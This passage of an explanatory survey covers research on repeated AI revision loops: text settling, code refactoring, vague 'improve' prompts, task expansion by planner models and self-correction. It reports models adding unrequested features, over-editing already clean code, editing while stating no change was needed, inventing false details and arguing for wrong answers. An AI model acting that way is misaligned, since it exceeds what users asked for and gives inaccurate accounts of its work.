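The result for polishing complicates this. Wang and colleagues also ran a loop with the instruction "Please polish the following text", which does not forbid returning the text unchanged. They again report a two-step cycle, with a τ of 0.86 compared with 0.80 for paraphrasing. The score doesn't measure how large the alternating changes were, but the model evidently kept making some. Unlike the ICML prompt, this instruction also gives the model no reason to stop.

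Experiments on code separate the instruction from the other explanations more cleanly. In a master's thesis at Saarland University, Hess (2025), in *Analyzing Iterative Code Refinement*, had GPT-4o-mini revise 221 Java files for five rounds in a memoryless loop at temperature zero. One instruction asked for better readability in general, another for better readability with respect to names, and a third for better readability with respect to comments. Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026), in *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, repeated the experiment with GPT-5.1 and 230 files. The table shows the percentage of lines that stayed the same in each round:

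| Instruction and model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, GPT-4o-mini | 54 | 86 | 96 | 98 | 98 |
| Names, GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 78 | 81 | 83 | 83 |
| Comments, GPT-4o-mini | 68 | 94 | 98 | 99 | 100 |
| General, GPT-5.1 | 45 | 76 | 86 | 89 | 92 |

On the same files, GPT-4o-mini stopped making changes when the instruction was about comments but kept going when it was about names. In the fifth round it was still renaming on 15% of the lines. Some of this renaming went back and forth. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the changed lines in round 5 were closer to those in round 3 (0.96) than to those in round 4 (0.94). The gap is small, so the files as a whole were not switching neatly between two versions.

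Neither instruction required a change, so such a requirement cannot be the whole explanation. Hess suggests that the model has several plausible names to choose from and, with no record of earlier versions, returns to familiar ones. For example, a variable could be called "total" or "sum", and neither is clearly better. By contrast, once the model has added a missing comment, there is little left to do.

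**Model generation.** GPT-5.1 settled more slowly than the older GPT-4o-mini. Under the general instruction, 8% of its lines were still changing or moving in round 5, against 2% for GPT-4o-mini. Under the naming instruction, GPT-5.1 renamed things on about 20% of the lines per round. Peitek and colleagues describe the larger models they tried as more "opinionated", meaning that they made more changes. Their comparison mixes age with size, since GPT-4o-mini is a small model, but it does not support the idea that GPT-5.5 left the abstracts alone because it is newer.

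The difference between the instructions was also less clear with the newer model, GPT-5.1. The comment instruction led to some back-and-forth edits too, mainly in files from which the researchers had removed the comments or the meaningful names. An instruction that prevents these edits in one model may therefore not fully prevent them in another.

A scientific abstract full of methods and numbers leaves less room for rewording than an everyday sentence, which may have helped the abstracts settle. But the type of text cannot explain the difference between naming and commenting in the same Java files. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, τ also varied by task, from 0.65 for switching between formal and informal style to 0.87 for translating into Chinese and back. These two tasks provide little evidence about whether text settles, because a loop that alternates between two styles or languages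 has two steps by design.

The instruction is the best supported of the three explanations, but neither study tested it directly. A direct test would give GPT-5.5 the ICML abstracts with only an instruction to polish them, and give GPT-4o-mini the full ICML prompt.

Studies that track loops with embeddings reach similar conclusions. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that prompt design determines whether successive versions converge or diverge. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) describes oscillation as a third possibility and notes that sampling affects the observed path. A single run could therefore appear to reach an attractor by chance, which is a reason to repeat runs and to perturb them.

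### Do different texts end up in the same place?

Loops may also pull different texts towards a shared attractor, which is a stronger claim than that each text settles individually. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), a study of programs that models repeatedly modify, summarises two experiments that support this claim. Perez and colleagues passed texts from model to model, as in the game of telephone, and found that toxicity, positivity and difficulty moved towards equilibrium values. Hintze and colleagues had models repeatedly turn text into an image and then describe the image in text. Across 700 runs and seven temperature settings, the images converged on just 12 dominant motifs.

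The image result does not show that repeated revision tends towards generic output, although *Mutation Without Variation* treats it as evidence that repeated generation does so in any medium. A caption leaves out most of what is in an image, so a loop between images and captions quickly loses its starting material. The ICML abstracts kept most of their characters, and the model had their titles in every round. They may have come to share a style, but they remained different abstracts. The telephone result is also narrow, because two texts can be equally positive and have nothing else in common.

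Different models seem to share some preferences. When Wang and colleagues used Llama 3 8B to calculate the probability of other models' paraphrases, that probability rose over successive rounds. This may be why switching between models did not break the cycle.

The evidence that repeated revision makes different versions of code converge is weaker than it first appears. Both Saarland experiments started from three variants of each file: the original, one with meaningless names, and one with no comments. With GPT-5.1, the similarity between each pair of variants ended up near 0.87, which Peitek and colleagues interpret as convergence on similar code. But the original and the comment-free variant had started at 0.98, so they became less alike. The other pairs started at about 0.85 and barely changed. Variants can end up equally similar to one another without converging.

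The researchers also point out that all three variants ended with about 73 lines of code and six methods (named blocks of code that do one job). The variants had started with equal counts, so this shows that the model treated them alike but not that it made them more similar. In the thesis, the starting file still affected the result after the loop had settled. Files that began without comments still had almost none after five rounds of the general instruction, while the others kept about 17 lines of comments each.

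### A settled text need not be a good one

The settled abstracts seem to have improved. Wu and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compare the seed, first revision and tenth revision of ten abstracts revised at temperature zero. It picked the tenth every time. On a five-point scale, average clarity rose from 4.0 for the seed to 4.7 after one round and 5.0 after ten. Conciseness rose from 3.9 to 4.2 to 5.0, and scientific style from 3.5 to 4.1 to 5.0. The score for unnecessary change, where lower is better, also rose, from 1.0 to 1.5 to 1.6. Abstracts at this temperature typically stopped changing by the third round, so the rounds after that can have added little.

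Every version scored a perfect 5.0 for technical fidelity. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because no human expert checked the scores and the judges that Chen, Chen and colleagues tested usually missed the removal of a hedge such as "may".

A loop settles when the model has no more changes to make. That depends on the model and its instruction, and doesn't show that the text does its job. For example, a loop can settle on the notice with the wrong day, Thursday, because a model without access to the plumber's schedule has no basis for correcting it. An instruction to preserve all claims would even preserve the mistake.

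Code can lose something useful before it settles. Hess chose files from a collection that already followed good practice, yet under the general instruction the average number of comment lines fell from about 28.5 to 17 in the first round, and later rounds did not restore them. Removing a redundant comment can make code easier to read, but a comment may record why a programmer fixed a bug in a particular way. The thesis did not measure whether people found the settled code more readable.

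A few settled programs also stopped working properly. Peitek and colleagues ran 59,489 unit tests across the versions of 154 files, and 1,070 failed. The pass rate fell by less than one percentage point per round, and some tests failed even on the original files because of the test set-up. The new errors typically affected unusual cases, such as empty input. A later round sometimes fixed one of these errors, but the model had no access to the tests and was revising the code only for readability.

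*Imagine How an AI Would Rewrite This Text* describes a more extreme, informal experiment in which a writer had an unnamed model repeatedly rewrite a paragraph of nearly 180 words. The paragraph included instructions to remove its style and even its meaning, so some loss was requested. After about a dozen rounds, it had shrunk to a string of fragments. Its length hardly changed after that, and by the end the model was replacing "reduction" with "decay", "decay" with "erosion", and "erosion" with "reduction" again.

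## What does a model do when told only to improve or expand something?

The instruction "make it better" doesn't define "better". A landlord who asks for a better notice about the water might want it shorter, friendlier or harder to miss, and a change that helps with one of these can hurt another. Without a stated standard, the model has to choose one, and in a loop where it has no memory of earlier rounds, it chooses again every round.

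Vague requests often work. In *Can LLMs write better code*, Willison explains that each prompt includes the conversation so far, so the model in effect receives some code and a request for ways to improve it. Models can suggest many changes, but the user may have no use for some of them.

### "Write better code"

In *write better code*, Woolf (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a small programming problem. The program had to take a million random integers between 1 and 100,000, select those whose digits add up to 30, and find the difference between the smallest and the largest of them. Woolf then replied "write better code" four times, keeping the whole conversation in the prompt each time.

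| Version | Speed compared with the first | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 1 (657 milliseconds) | A simple loop |
| Revision 1 | 2.7 times | Works out all digit sums in advance |
| Revision 2 | 5.1 times, after Woolf fixed bugs by hand | Handles numbers in bulk and in parallel |
| Revision 3 | 4.1 times | Adds more structure and a slower digit sum |
| Revision 4 | About 100 times (6 milliseconds) | Compiles the digit sums to machine code |

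When asked for better code, Claude made the program faster, as Woolf wanted, but also made it more like a large company's software. The fourth revision added what Claude labeled "enterprise-level features": performance logging for a monitoring system, a graceful shutdown routine, and a formatted table of results. A short calculation needs none of these, so they fit the definition of overengineering in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026), which covers abstractions, options and infrastructure that the problem does not require.

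The first revision also made the program return three numbers (the difference, the smallest number and the largest) instead of one. Any other program that expected a single number would now fail, although the calculation was correct.

This was one conversation with one model about one problem, and its author repaired the second revision, so it can't show how often repeated requests help. It does show that a late round can bring a large gain, since speed fell in the third revision and then rose about 25-fold in the fourth. A user who stopped at the first setback would have missed most of the improvement. The model is also old. By February 2026, Woolf (quoted in Willison, 2026) considered Claude Opus 4.5 and later models an order of magnitude better than coding models released only months before them.

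### Twelve turns of "improve it"

Javaji and colleagues ran the most systematic test of vague requests. They gave four models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B) 50 tasks in each of three domains: proposing a scientific idea from a keyword, writing code with Python's data libraries, and solving olympiad-level mathematics problems. Each conversation lasted twelve turns. Unit tests checked the code, and a fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the ideas and graded the mathematics.

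Every domain had five instructions. Three were vague requests to improve the work, make it better or refine it. The other two asked for something specific: novelty or practicality for ideas, speed or readability for code, and more detail or a different method for mathematics.

The paper gives two versions of the vague instructions. In the description of the method, they begin by telling the model that its work "can be better", but in the appendix they begin with "is good" instead. The appendix is probably right about what the models received, since its list is presented as the exact strings. The difference matters because "can be better" implies a fault, whereas "is good" gives the model less reason to change anything. If the models received the "is good" version, little prompting was enough to produce the changes described below.

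When models were told to make an idea more novel and surprising, Claude moved furthest from its first answer, with an average drift of 0.734. GPT-3.5 reached 0.702 and GPT-OSS-20B 0.657. Llama reached only 0.384 and mostly repeated itself. By the last turn, about 8% of Llama's phrases were new, compared with 84% of Claude's.

One of Claude's runs began with the keyword "ocean currents" and a plan for swarms of small sensors that harvest energy and follow the currents. The second version replaced the sensors with engineered microbes. The third described quantum-entangled organisms that sensed the future, and the tenth described the ocean as the universe's deleted browser history. Within three turns, the originality rating rose from 6 to 9 out of 10 and stayed there, while the feasibility rating fell from 5 to 1 and did not recover.

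Claude was following its instruction, which mentioned only novelty and surprise. When asked for practicality instead, it produced ideas that scored nearly perfectly for clarity and feasibility by the eighth turn.

Even the three vague instructions had different effects. On turn 11, Claude's ideas changed by 0.206 from the previous version under "improve", nearly as much as the 0.219 under the novelty instruction, but by only 0.082 under "refine". Under the novelty instruction, Claude's ideas were still changing by about 0.2 per turn at the end, which contradicts Javaji and colleagues' statement that all the models settled into small changes by turn 5.

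**Code.** Claude passed 90% of the tasks on its first answer in one set of runs, and its pass rate then fell quickly. Meanwhile its programs grew. This table shows the average length of the code on turn 11 as a multiple of the first answer:

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve | 20.9 | 32.7 | 4.9 |
| Make it better | 43.3 | 33.9 | 4.5 |
| Refine | 44.1 | 21.2 | 3.5 |
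| Maximise speed | 14.8 | 8.6 | 2.3 |
| Maximise readability | 10.0 | 11.0 | 4.2 |

A five-line answer that grows 44-fold becomes 220 lines. The word "refine" kept Claude's ideas close to their starting point but led Claude to write its longest programs, so a word's effect in one domain is a poor guide to its effect in another.

As its code grew, Claude kept adding new material that the task did not need, rather than only repeating itself. On the last turn, between 43% and 64% of the phrases in its code were still new, depending on the instruction, although Javaji and colleagues describe a near-total collapse in new phrases.

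In a sample run, Llama wrote code to label the even-numbered marks on a set of charts and was then told only to make the code better. It made the code faster by storing the labels in advance, removing loops and cutting the number of lookups, though the time saved would be too small to notice. The judge's score for how well the code suited the problem fell from 7 to 2 in one turn and later to 1.

Claude's average accuracy in mathematics across the five instructions rose from 32.4% on the first turn to 45.2% on the twelfth, and Llama's rose from 6.9% to 40.5%. Most of the new correct answers came after the seventh turn. The instruction to explain each step in more detail produced by far the highest final accuracy, at 76% for Claude, 82% for Llama and 74% for GPT-OSS-20B. Llama's final accuracy under the other four instructions averaged about 29%.

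Writing out each step may explain the gain by giving the model more chances to catch a mistake. But the gain should be treated with caution because it is so large. Llama, a small model, would have gone from solving one hard problem in fourteen to four in five, and overtaken Claude. Gemini judged whether each answer matched the correct one, and it gave Llama's reasoning an average of only 3.7 out of 10 on the final turn. Checking the final answers for an exact match with the correct ones would show whether the gain is real.

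A model could also lose a correct answer during a run. One problem was, in effect, to find the size at which a certain network of numbers becomes connected, which is 14. Told to improve its solution, Claude answered 15 for two turns, 14 for the next four, and 15 for the last six, with new arguments for the wrong answer in the later versions.

Javaji and colleagues see a general pattern in which models first converge, then drift, then collapse. The mathematics results do not fit this pattern, because average scores peaked late in the loop.

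### Did the code get worse, or did the task go missing?

These twelve-turn loops were memoryless, so from the second turn on the models no longer saw the task description or any surrounding code supplied with it. Because the unit tests still checked the original task, a falling pass rate could mean that the models revised badly or that they no longer knew what the program had to do.

Tests can be strict about details that look arbitrary in the code, such as the name of a function or the form of its result. Woolf's loop changed the form of the result in its first revision even though the task was still in the prompt. Without the task, a model has even less information about which details to keep. In the chart-label run, one of the two failures was an error for a missing function, "plot_solution".

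Peitek and colleagues also ran a memoryless loop, but on complete Java files, and the pass rate fell by less than one percentage point per round. A complete file contains many of the names and connections that tests rely on, while a snippet of a few lines may contain almost none. This result supports the missing-task explanation only loosely, because the models, instructions and programming language also differed.

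The missing task probably does not explain every failure. The chart-label code passed its tests on ten of the twelve turns, although Llama saw the task only on the first. The run's other failure was a missing closing quotation mark, which a reminder of the task would not have prevented.

Repeating the experiment with the task description in every prompt and nothing else changed would separate the two explanations. If the pass rate held steady, that would suggest the missing description caused the decline. Javaji and colleagues advise stopping or restarting if correct code does not appear within the first few turns. Until someone runs this test, their advice has good support only for loops that drop the task description.

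The ideas have the same problem. Only the first prompt set a limit of 100 to 200 words and asked for an idea that was original, feasible, clear and useful. Llama's ideas grew more than sixteenfold under the novelty instruction, so even a 100-word idea would grow to more than 1,600 words. This fails the original request, but the model had no access to the limit when revising. The mathematics may have suffered less because a written solution tends to restate enough of the problem for a reader to continue from it.

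### When little is left to improve

Output also grows when the model can see the whole conversation. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. They chose 60 Java programs that were already clean, made up of 50 standard algorithms and 10 highly graded pieces of student coursework. A simulated user asked for more refactoring ten times without saying what to change or why. The agents ran on two Claude models (Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini), all much newer than the models Javaji and colleagues used.

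Scores on automated checks of complexity and common signs of poor design improved sharply in the first turn, then levelled off. The agents kept editing anyway, leaving the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 turns. On the algorithms, Opus 4.8 first stopped editing after about three turns on average and Sonnet 4.6 after about five, while the GPT models usually continued until the end or close to it. By their first stops, Sonnet had changed 8 times as many lines as the original program contained, and GPT-5.4 had changed 31 times as many.

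The edits mostly added structure. Over ten turns on an algorithm, Opus 4.8 added an average of 42 named parts, such as functions and classes, and removed about 7. GPT-5.5 split code into new functions or classes eight times per program and merged them back 0.3 times. The parts of each program also came to depend more on one another, which makes later changes harder.

Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues call this over-compliance, and expected a good agent to stop after at most one pass. That standard is debatable, because a user who asks for refactoring ten times is asking for ten changes, and an agent that declines may be wrong about what the user wants. The opposing view is that when the code is already good, the agent should say so and ask for a concrete goal. Agents asked for a concrete goal in 275 of the turns in which they changed nothing.

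Some agents also seemed to contradict themselves. On the coursework, Opus 4.8 edited the code in 71.7% of the turns in which its reply or reasoning indicated that no change was needed. This figure probably overstates how often Opus 4.8 contradicted itself, because the keyword detector that identified these turns cannot distinguish "no change is needed" from a remark, after an edit, that the code needs no further change.

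The study shows that growth can occur even when the model remembers the task. The researchers did not check whether the refactored programs still worked, so the study provides no evidence on whether remembering the task protects correctness.

Programmers have noticed the same tendency informally. In December 2025, a programmer published the results of asking Claude 200 times in a loop to improve a codebase. Discussing it on the forum Hacker News, f311a (2025) wrote that models are good at finding bugs, but that 50–60% of their general improvements are worthless and they rarely call well-written code good enough. This is one person's impression. The 200-round loop is also far from normal use, and mainly tests what a model does long after it has run out of useful changes.

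Models seem to differ in whether they stop when free to do so. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own standing instructions and declare when they had finished. Two Claude models declared that they had finished in every run, while GPT-4o did so in only 11% of runs.

Useful changes can run out early with prose too. In *The allure of iterative improvement loops (AI experiments)*, the technical writer Johnson (2025) asked Gemini to assess and improve a blog post for ten rounds. Johnson judged the second and third AI drafts the best. In the last four rounds, Gemini mostly swapped words, and the result was full of awkward, pretentious phrases that Johnson would never use. Johnson discarded it and returned to the original.

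This was one essay, and its author, Johnson, was the only judge and knew the order of the drafts. But Johnson had hoped the loop would succeed, so a disappointing result was not inevitable, and authors are good judges of whether a text still sounds like them. Gemini's choice of standard resembles Claude's addition of enterprise features. Both models moved towards what looked more professional, whether or not it suited the purpose.

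### Naming the standard

Models add less unnecessary material when the request is more specific. In experiments by Javaji and colleagues, Claude's code grew 10 to 15 times when the instruction specified speed or readability, and 21 to 44 times when it was vague.

Asking a model to leave things alone also helps. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short Python functions and asked models to fix them. Each task was a single repair rather than a loop, but the results show what models do by default. In one case where changing a single line was enough, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, including input checks that no test required. When the prompt also asked the model to keep as much of the original code as possible, unnecessary editing fell by about a third, and the share of functions that passed their tests rose by 2.3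 percentage points. The added request therefore did not reduce correctness, at least when the right fix was small.

A model that has seen examples of a desired style may not keep to it when asked to improve its work. *Show and Tell* (2025) compared ways of keeping code short when a second request asks the model to enhance it. Models that had seen examples of compact code first wrote shorter programs, but those programs then grew at the same rate as the others. Explicit instructions did limit the growth.

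Asking a model to improve one quality can worsen others that the instruction doesn't mention. When Javaji and colleagues asked Claude for faster code, the rating for how well the code suited the problem fell from 9.3 to 2.4 out of 10. Similarly, an idea about ocean currents became more original but less feasible.

Woolf found a subtler problem after repeating the experiment with a definition of "fully optimized" code that included efficient algorithms and parallel processing and ruled out unnecessary code. Claude's first answer was 59 times as fast as the original program and far shorter than the enterprise version. After Woolf told Claude that the code was still not fully optimized, the next version was only 9 times as fast as the original, and wrong. Claude had switched to a trick that adds up digits in base 16, so the program calculated the digit sum of 12 as 12 instead of 3. The error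 remained through two more revisions, until Woolf pointed it out. The corrected program was 95 times as fast as the original.

The definition had therefore prevented the unwanted features but not the error. It did not mention correctness, perhaps because no programmer would think it necessary to ask for a correct answer. An instruction for a loop should name what to improve and what must stay the same, including what seems too obvious to mention.

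### Expanding a one-sentence request

A model asked to expand a text can invent false details. If a landlord asks for a longer notice, for example, the model could add that bottled water will be available in the lobby. That sentence fits the notice, but it is false unless the landlord has arranged for the water.

Some software developers let a model expand the request before any work begins. An engineer at Anthropic built a harness (software that organises a model's work) for creating whole applications over several hours. First, a model called the planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. Other copies of the model then build and test the application.

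One single-sentence request was for a tool for making retro video games, with editors for levels and characters, rules for character behavior, and a mode for playing the games. The planner turned it into 16 features to be built in ten stages. The features included everything in the request, plus animation, sound effects and music, an AI assistant for designing characters and levels, and a way to share finished games by link.

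There is a good case that this served the user. The phrase "features including" in the request left room for more than the items listed, and people who write one sentence rarely want only what they mention. The full harness also produced a better result than a single model working from the same sentence. The single model's application had a broken central feature, with characters that appeared on the screen but did not respond to the controls. The harness produced a game that the engineer could play, at more than 20 times the cost. The engineer found the AI assistant useful too.

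A tester can also check a program against a written specification. The engineer later asked a newer version of the harness for a music production program. The tester noticed that users could not drag clips along the timeline, and could object because the specification explicitly required that feature. The original one-sentence request had asked only for a "fully featured" program, which would have given the tester much less to check.

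But this evidence supports the harness as a whole more than it supports the planner. The harness differed from the single model in its planning, its division into stages and its testing, and any of these could explain why the game turned out better. The engineer also tried removing only the planner, and reports that the application then had fewer features. That is a fault only if the user wanted more features, which is in dispute.

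The first reason to think the planner replaces the request is its instructions. The engineer had told it to be ambitious about scope and to look for places to add AI features. The AI assistant in the game maker therefore reflects a decision by the engineer, who built the harness and was also the user in this experiment. Another user who typed the same sentence would get the same additions without having made that decision.

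Once the specification exists, it becomes the goal for the later steps. The builder works from it, and the tester reports departures from it. If the planner has guessed wrongly about what the user wants, careful testing makes the finished application match the wrong guess more closely. The engineer told the planner to avoid technical details because a mistake in them would spread to everything built on the plan, and a mistake about features can spread in the same way.

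Adding features also takes effort away from other work. In the music program, the tester praised the AI integration in its first review, but after the second review the record button still did not record anything. A user would probably have preferred working recording to the AI integration.

The planner could partly remedy this by marking each feature as requested, implied or invented and letting the user strike out items before the building starts, since deleting a line from a plan takes much less work than removing a finished feature. This would not help people who only discover what they want when they see it working. For them, a small first version with only the requested features would be a safer starting point than all 16.

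## Can a model fix its own errors by revising again?

When a task has a right answer, a request to improve the model's answer is less vague, because the model should correct a wrong answer and leave a right one unchanged. But the model usually can't determine whether its answer is right. Without an outside check, it has to evaluate the answer using the same question and knowledge that produced it.

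The 2024 survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* found no study in which models improved on general tasks just by criticising their own answers, except on tasks that suit the method. Results from 2026 are more favourable but vary widely by task and model.

### Finding an error and repairing it

To fix an error, a model must both find it and replace it with something better. Suppose a model is asked for 17 × 24, which is 408. If it answers correctly, it may then wrongly suspect a mistake and change the answer to 418. If it first answers 418, it may overlook the mistake, or notice it but change the answer to 398, which is also wrong.

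Tao and colleagues separately measured how well five models from 2024 and early 2025 found and repaired their own errors on multiple-choice questions about mathematical reasoning. The models changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they had some ability to find errors. To test repair alone, the researchers then told the models whether each answer was right, without giving the correct one. Each question had four options, so a model that guessed among the remaining three after a wrong answer would be right 33.3% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 repaired 41.3% of its wrong answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2% and GPT-4o 33.4%, but Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B repaired only about 17%. Those two must often have kept an answer they had been told was wrong, or switched to another wrong one.

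The signal still helped every model, partly by preventing unnecessary changes to correct answers. When told that an answer was right, models kept it at least 97% of the time.

In a long solution, a model also has to locate the faulty step. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which models write their reasoning one complete step at a time, name the first wrong step, and start again from just before it. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, this method improved results by 20–40%. Some improvement is almost guaranteed when only wrong answers are retried, since right answers are left alone. But the method also did better than the same procedure applied to reasoning that wasn't divided into steps, so the clear steps probably made errors easier to locate. When models had to judge their own answers,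 the net gain was smaller, and existing self-correction methods could break more answers than they fixed.

More capable models may not be better at correcting their own errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) tested three older models on 500 school mathematics problems and found that the strongest, a DeepSeek model, corrected only 17% of its errors, while the two weaker models corrected 1.6 to 1.7 times that share. The paper suggests that strong models make "deeper" errors, which is plausible because the problems a strong model gets wrong tend to be hard. However, DeepSeek made only 30 errors, so the 17% is about five answers.

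Newer models also have trouble recognising their own correct work. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), GPT-5.4-mini attempted 86 competition problems eight times each. At least one attempt was correct on 54.7% of the problems, but the model picked a correct attempt on only 41.9%.

### How false alarms cancel out repairs

As an earlier example showed, false alarms do more damage when most answers are already right. With A as the starting accuracy, r as the share of wrong answers repaired and b as the share of right answers broken, a round of revision breaks even when

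r / b = A / (1 − A)

Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that revision is less likely to help a model that is already accurate. At 75% accuracy, a model must repair wrong answers at 3 times the rate it breaks right ones just to maintain its accuracy. At 95%, the ratio must be 19, so a model that breaks more than about 5.3% of its right answers loses accuracy even if it repairs every wrong one.

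Reitich applies this to a well-known failure. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 answer 200 school mathematics problems and then review its own work, and the number of right answers fell from 191 to 183. GPT-4 could have made 8 right answers wrong and corrected none of its 9 errors, or made 17 wrong and corrected all 9. It therefore made between 4% and 9% of its right answers wrong, but the share of its errors that it corrected could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

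The same rates can also predict a longer loop. Liu and Meng (2026), in *When Does LLM Self-Correction Help?*, treat repeated revision as a Markov process, in which an answer's chance of being right after a round depends only on whether it was right before. If r and b stay the same, accuracy moves towards

A* = r / (r + b)

With the rates from the earlier example, 0.30 and 0.15, A* is 66.7%, so accuracy that starts below that figure would rise towards it, and accuracy that starts above would fall towards it. In practice the rates will probably change, because a loop tends to fix the easy errors first.

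False alarms are common when models critique code. *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, from the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), applied Self-Refine to programming problems. Critic models reported nonexistent flaws in working programs, and the revising model then introduced real bugs. The loop did not reliably raise the share of correct programs and often lowered it. A smaller critic model, meant to save money, raised more false alarms and caused so many extra rounds that the total cost went up. *ExeCRE* (2026) reports that two other code-correction methods also triggered needless corrections to many working programs.

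Extra material in the prompt can make a model break more working programs when it revises them. Reitich had a model revise 357 programs that passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When the prompt also included material written by another model, it broke 100. The models were small and older, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 openly available models with a single revision and no outside feedback. Accuracy fell for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no questions about a passage, 10 of 28 on school mathematics, and 9 of 26 on inferring causes from correlations. The wording of the revision request also matters. Zhang compared five instructions on the yes-or-no questions across 11 models, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral instruction lowered it least, while more forceful instructions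 to switch answers increased harmful changes more than helpful ones.

Zhang also found some very large gains. Llama 3.1 8B's score on school mathematics rose from 17.4% to 43.0%, as it corrected 381 wrong answers but changed 44 right ones to wrong. But 17.4% is suspiciously low for such problems. Zhang's set-up differed between models and cut some models' reasoning short, so part of the gain may come from finishing answers rather than correcting them.

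### Contextual drag

A model can recognise that a draft is wrong and still be misled by it. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is named after the tendency of errors in a visible draft to lead to similar errors in later attempts.

They tested 11 models on problems from mathematics contests, and the eight openly available ones also on science, code and puzzles. They kept only problems that strong open models sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Each model solved a problem either from scratch or after reading one or two wrong solutions, with an instruction to check each solution before writing its own. These are the percentages of correct attempts on 13 problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME):

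| Model | From scratch | After one wrong draft | After two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 | 55.3 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 |

The strongest models' scores dropped only a little, and on some of the other contests they didn't drop at all. These small drops are uncertain because there were so few problems. The open models' scores dropped much more, and most of those models also did worse on the larger sets of science, code and puzzle problems.

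In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. A program can represent each solution as a tree and count the edits needed to turn one tree into another. When models wrote solutions after reading a wrong draft, their trees were closer to that draft's tree than when they wrote solutions from scratch. The models were reusing the structure of the failed calculation without copying it outright.

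Labelling the draft as wrong and warning the model not to copy it did not remove the effect. When Cheng and colleagues looked only at attempts in which the model had correctly judged the draft wrong, two Nemotron models largely recovered, but GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than from scratch. Some models can therefore recognize that a draft is wrong and still do worse for having seen it.

When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly refined its own solutions, its accuracy gradually fell. When it instead made independent attempts and took the most common final answer (majority voting), its accuracy rose steadily with the number of attempts. An error in one independent attempt cannot carry over into another. But GPT-OSS-20B was among the models most affected by contextual drag, so the result may not hold for GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. Voting also works only when a program can match the answers, as it can with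 numbers. Ten versions of the landlord's notice would probably all differ, leaving no most common version to choose.

Cleaning up the draft helps. In one method, the model first writes a fresh strategy, then keeps only the correct and useful steps of the old draft. On graduate-level science questions, this raised GPT-OSS-20B's score from 16.9% to 43.7%, still slightly below the 47.0% it scored from scratch. Nemotron-32B benefited more, scoring 92.0% on one mathematics contest with a filtered draft and 80.4% from scratch, so even a failed attempt can contain something useful.

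### Most of the gain comes early

*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, also from ICML 2026, gave GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 up to ten attempts to repair each program that had failed its tests. The first attempt produced 53% of the total gain in the share of tests passed, so a loop that stopped there would have missed almost half of the gain.

Of the programs that never recovered, about 38% stayed unchanged for ten attempts when the model was given only a critique, and about 49% did when it was given the full history of earlier attempts. Including the history did not raise the recovery rate, and on a set of competition problems it lowered the rate by 7.5 percentage points.

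The loop was 36 times as likely to fix a failed program if at least one of the model's other first attempts at the same task had passed. It therefore mostly fixed programs for tasks the model could already solve some of the time. A fresh attempt might have worked as well, and comparing ten repairs with ten fresh attempts on the same tasks would settle this.

Tao and colleagues tracked up to five passes on their mathematics questions. They measured each pass by how much it raised the probability of the correct answer:

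ΔI = log₂ p(k) − log₂ p(k − 1)

Here p(k) is the share of repeated runs that give the correct answer after pass k. A rise from 50% to 60% is a gain of about 0.26 bits, and a fall gives a negative number. They used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 to compare three kinds of revision:

| What the model revises from | Result over repeated passes |
|---|---|
| Its own previous answer | Almost no gain from the start |
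| Two independent first answers of its own | Sometimes a larger first change, but nothing lasting |
| Another model's first answer | A gain at the first pass if the other model is stronger, then almost none |

The gain disappeared when the stronger model revised the weaker one's answer instead. The two models made different errors on about 30% of the questions, but this variety did not keep the improvement going. Javaji and colleagues found late gains in mathematics when they asked for more detail, which remains an exception to the early pattern.

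### Comparing models with people

The same study gave people and models the same questions and then showed them an earlier answer, which they could keep or change. The people were paid online workers without special expertise. Their average accuracy on the mathematics questions rose from 83.0% to 88.0%, while the models ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 0.5. On questions about the order of events, people gained 1.8 points and the models' results were mixed.

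In a third task, people and models guessed a reviewer's 1-to-10 rating of a film. When they revised their guesses, people's average squared error fell from 2.43 to 2.00, while every model's rose. This is partly because people had more room to improve. Even the average person's revised ratings were less accurate than the first ratings of four of the five models.

The instructions may also have made the models look worse by presenting the earlier answer as another annotator's and asking the model to agree or disagree, which invites changes. When the researchers instead told models to revise a film rating only if they found a specific error, the models made far fewer changes and did less harm, but still some.

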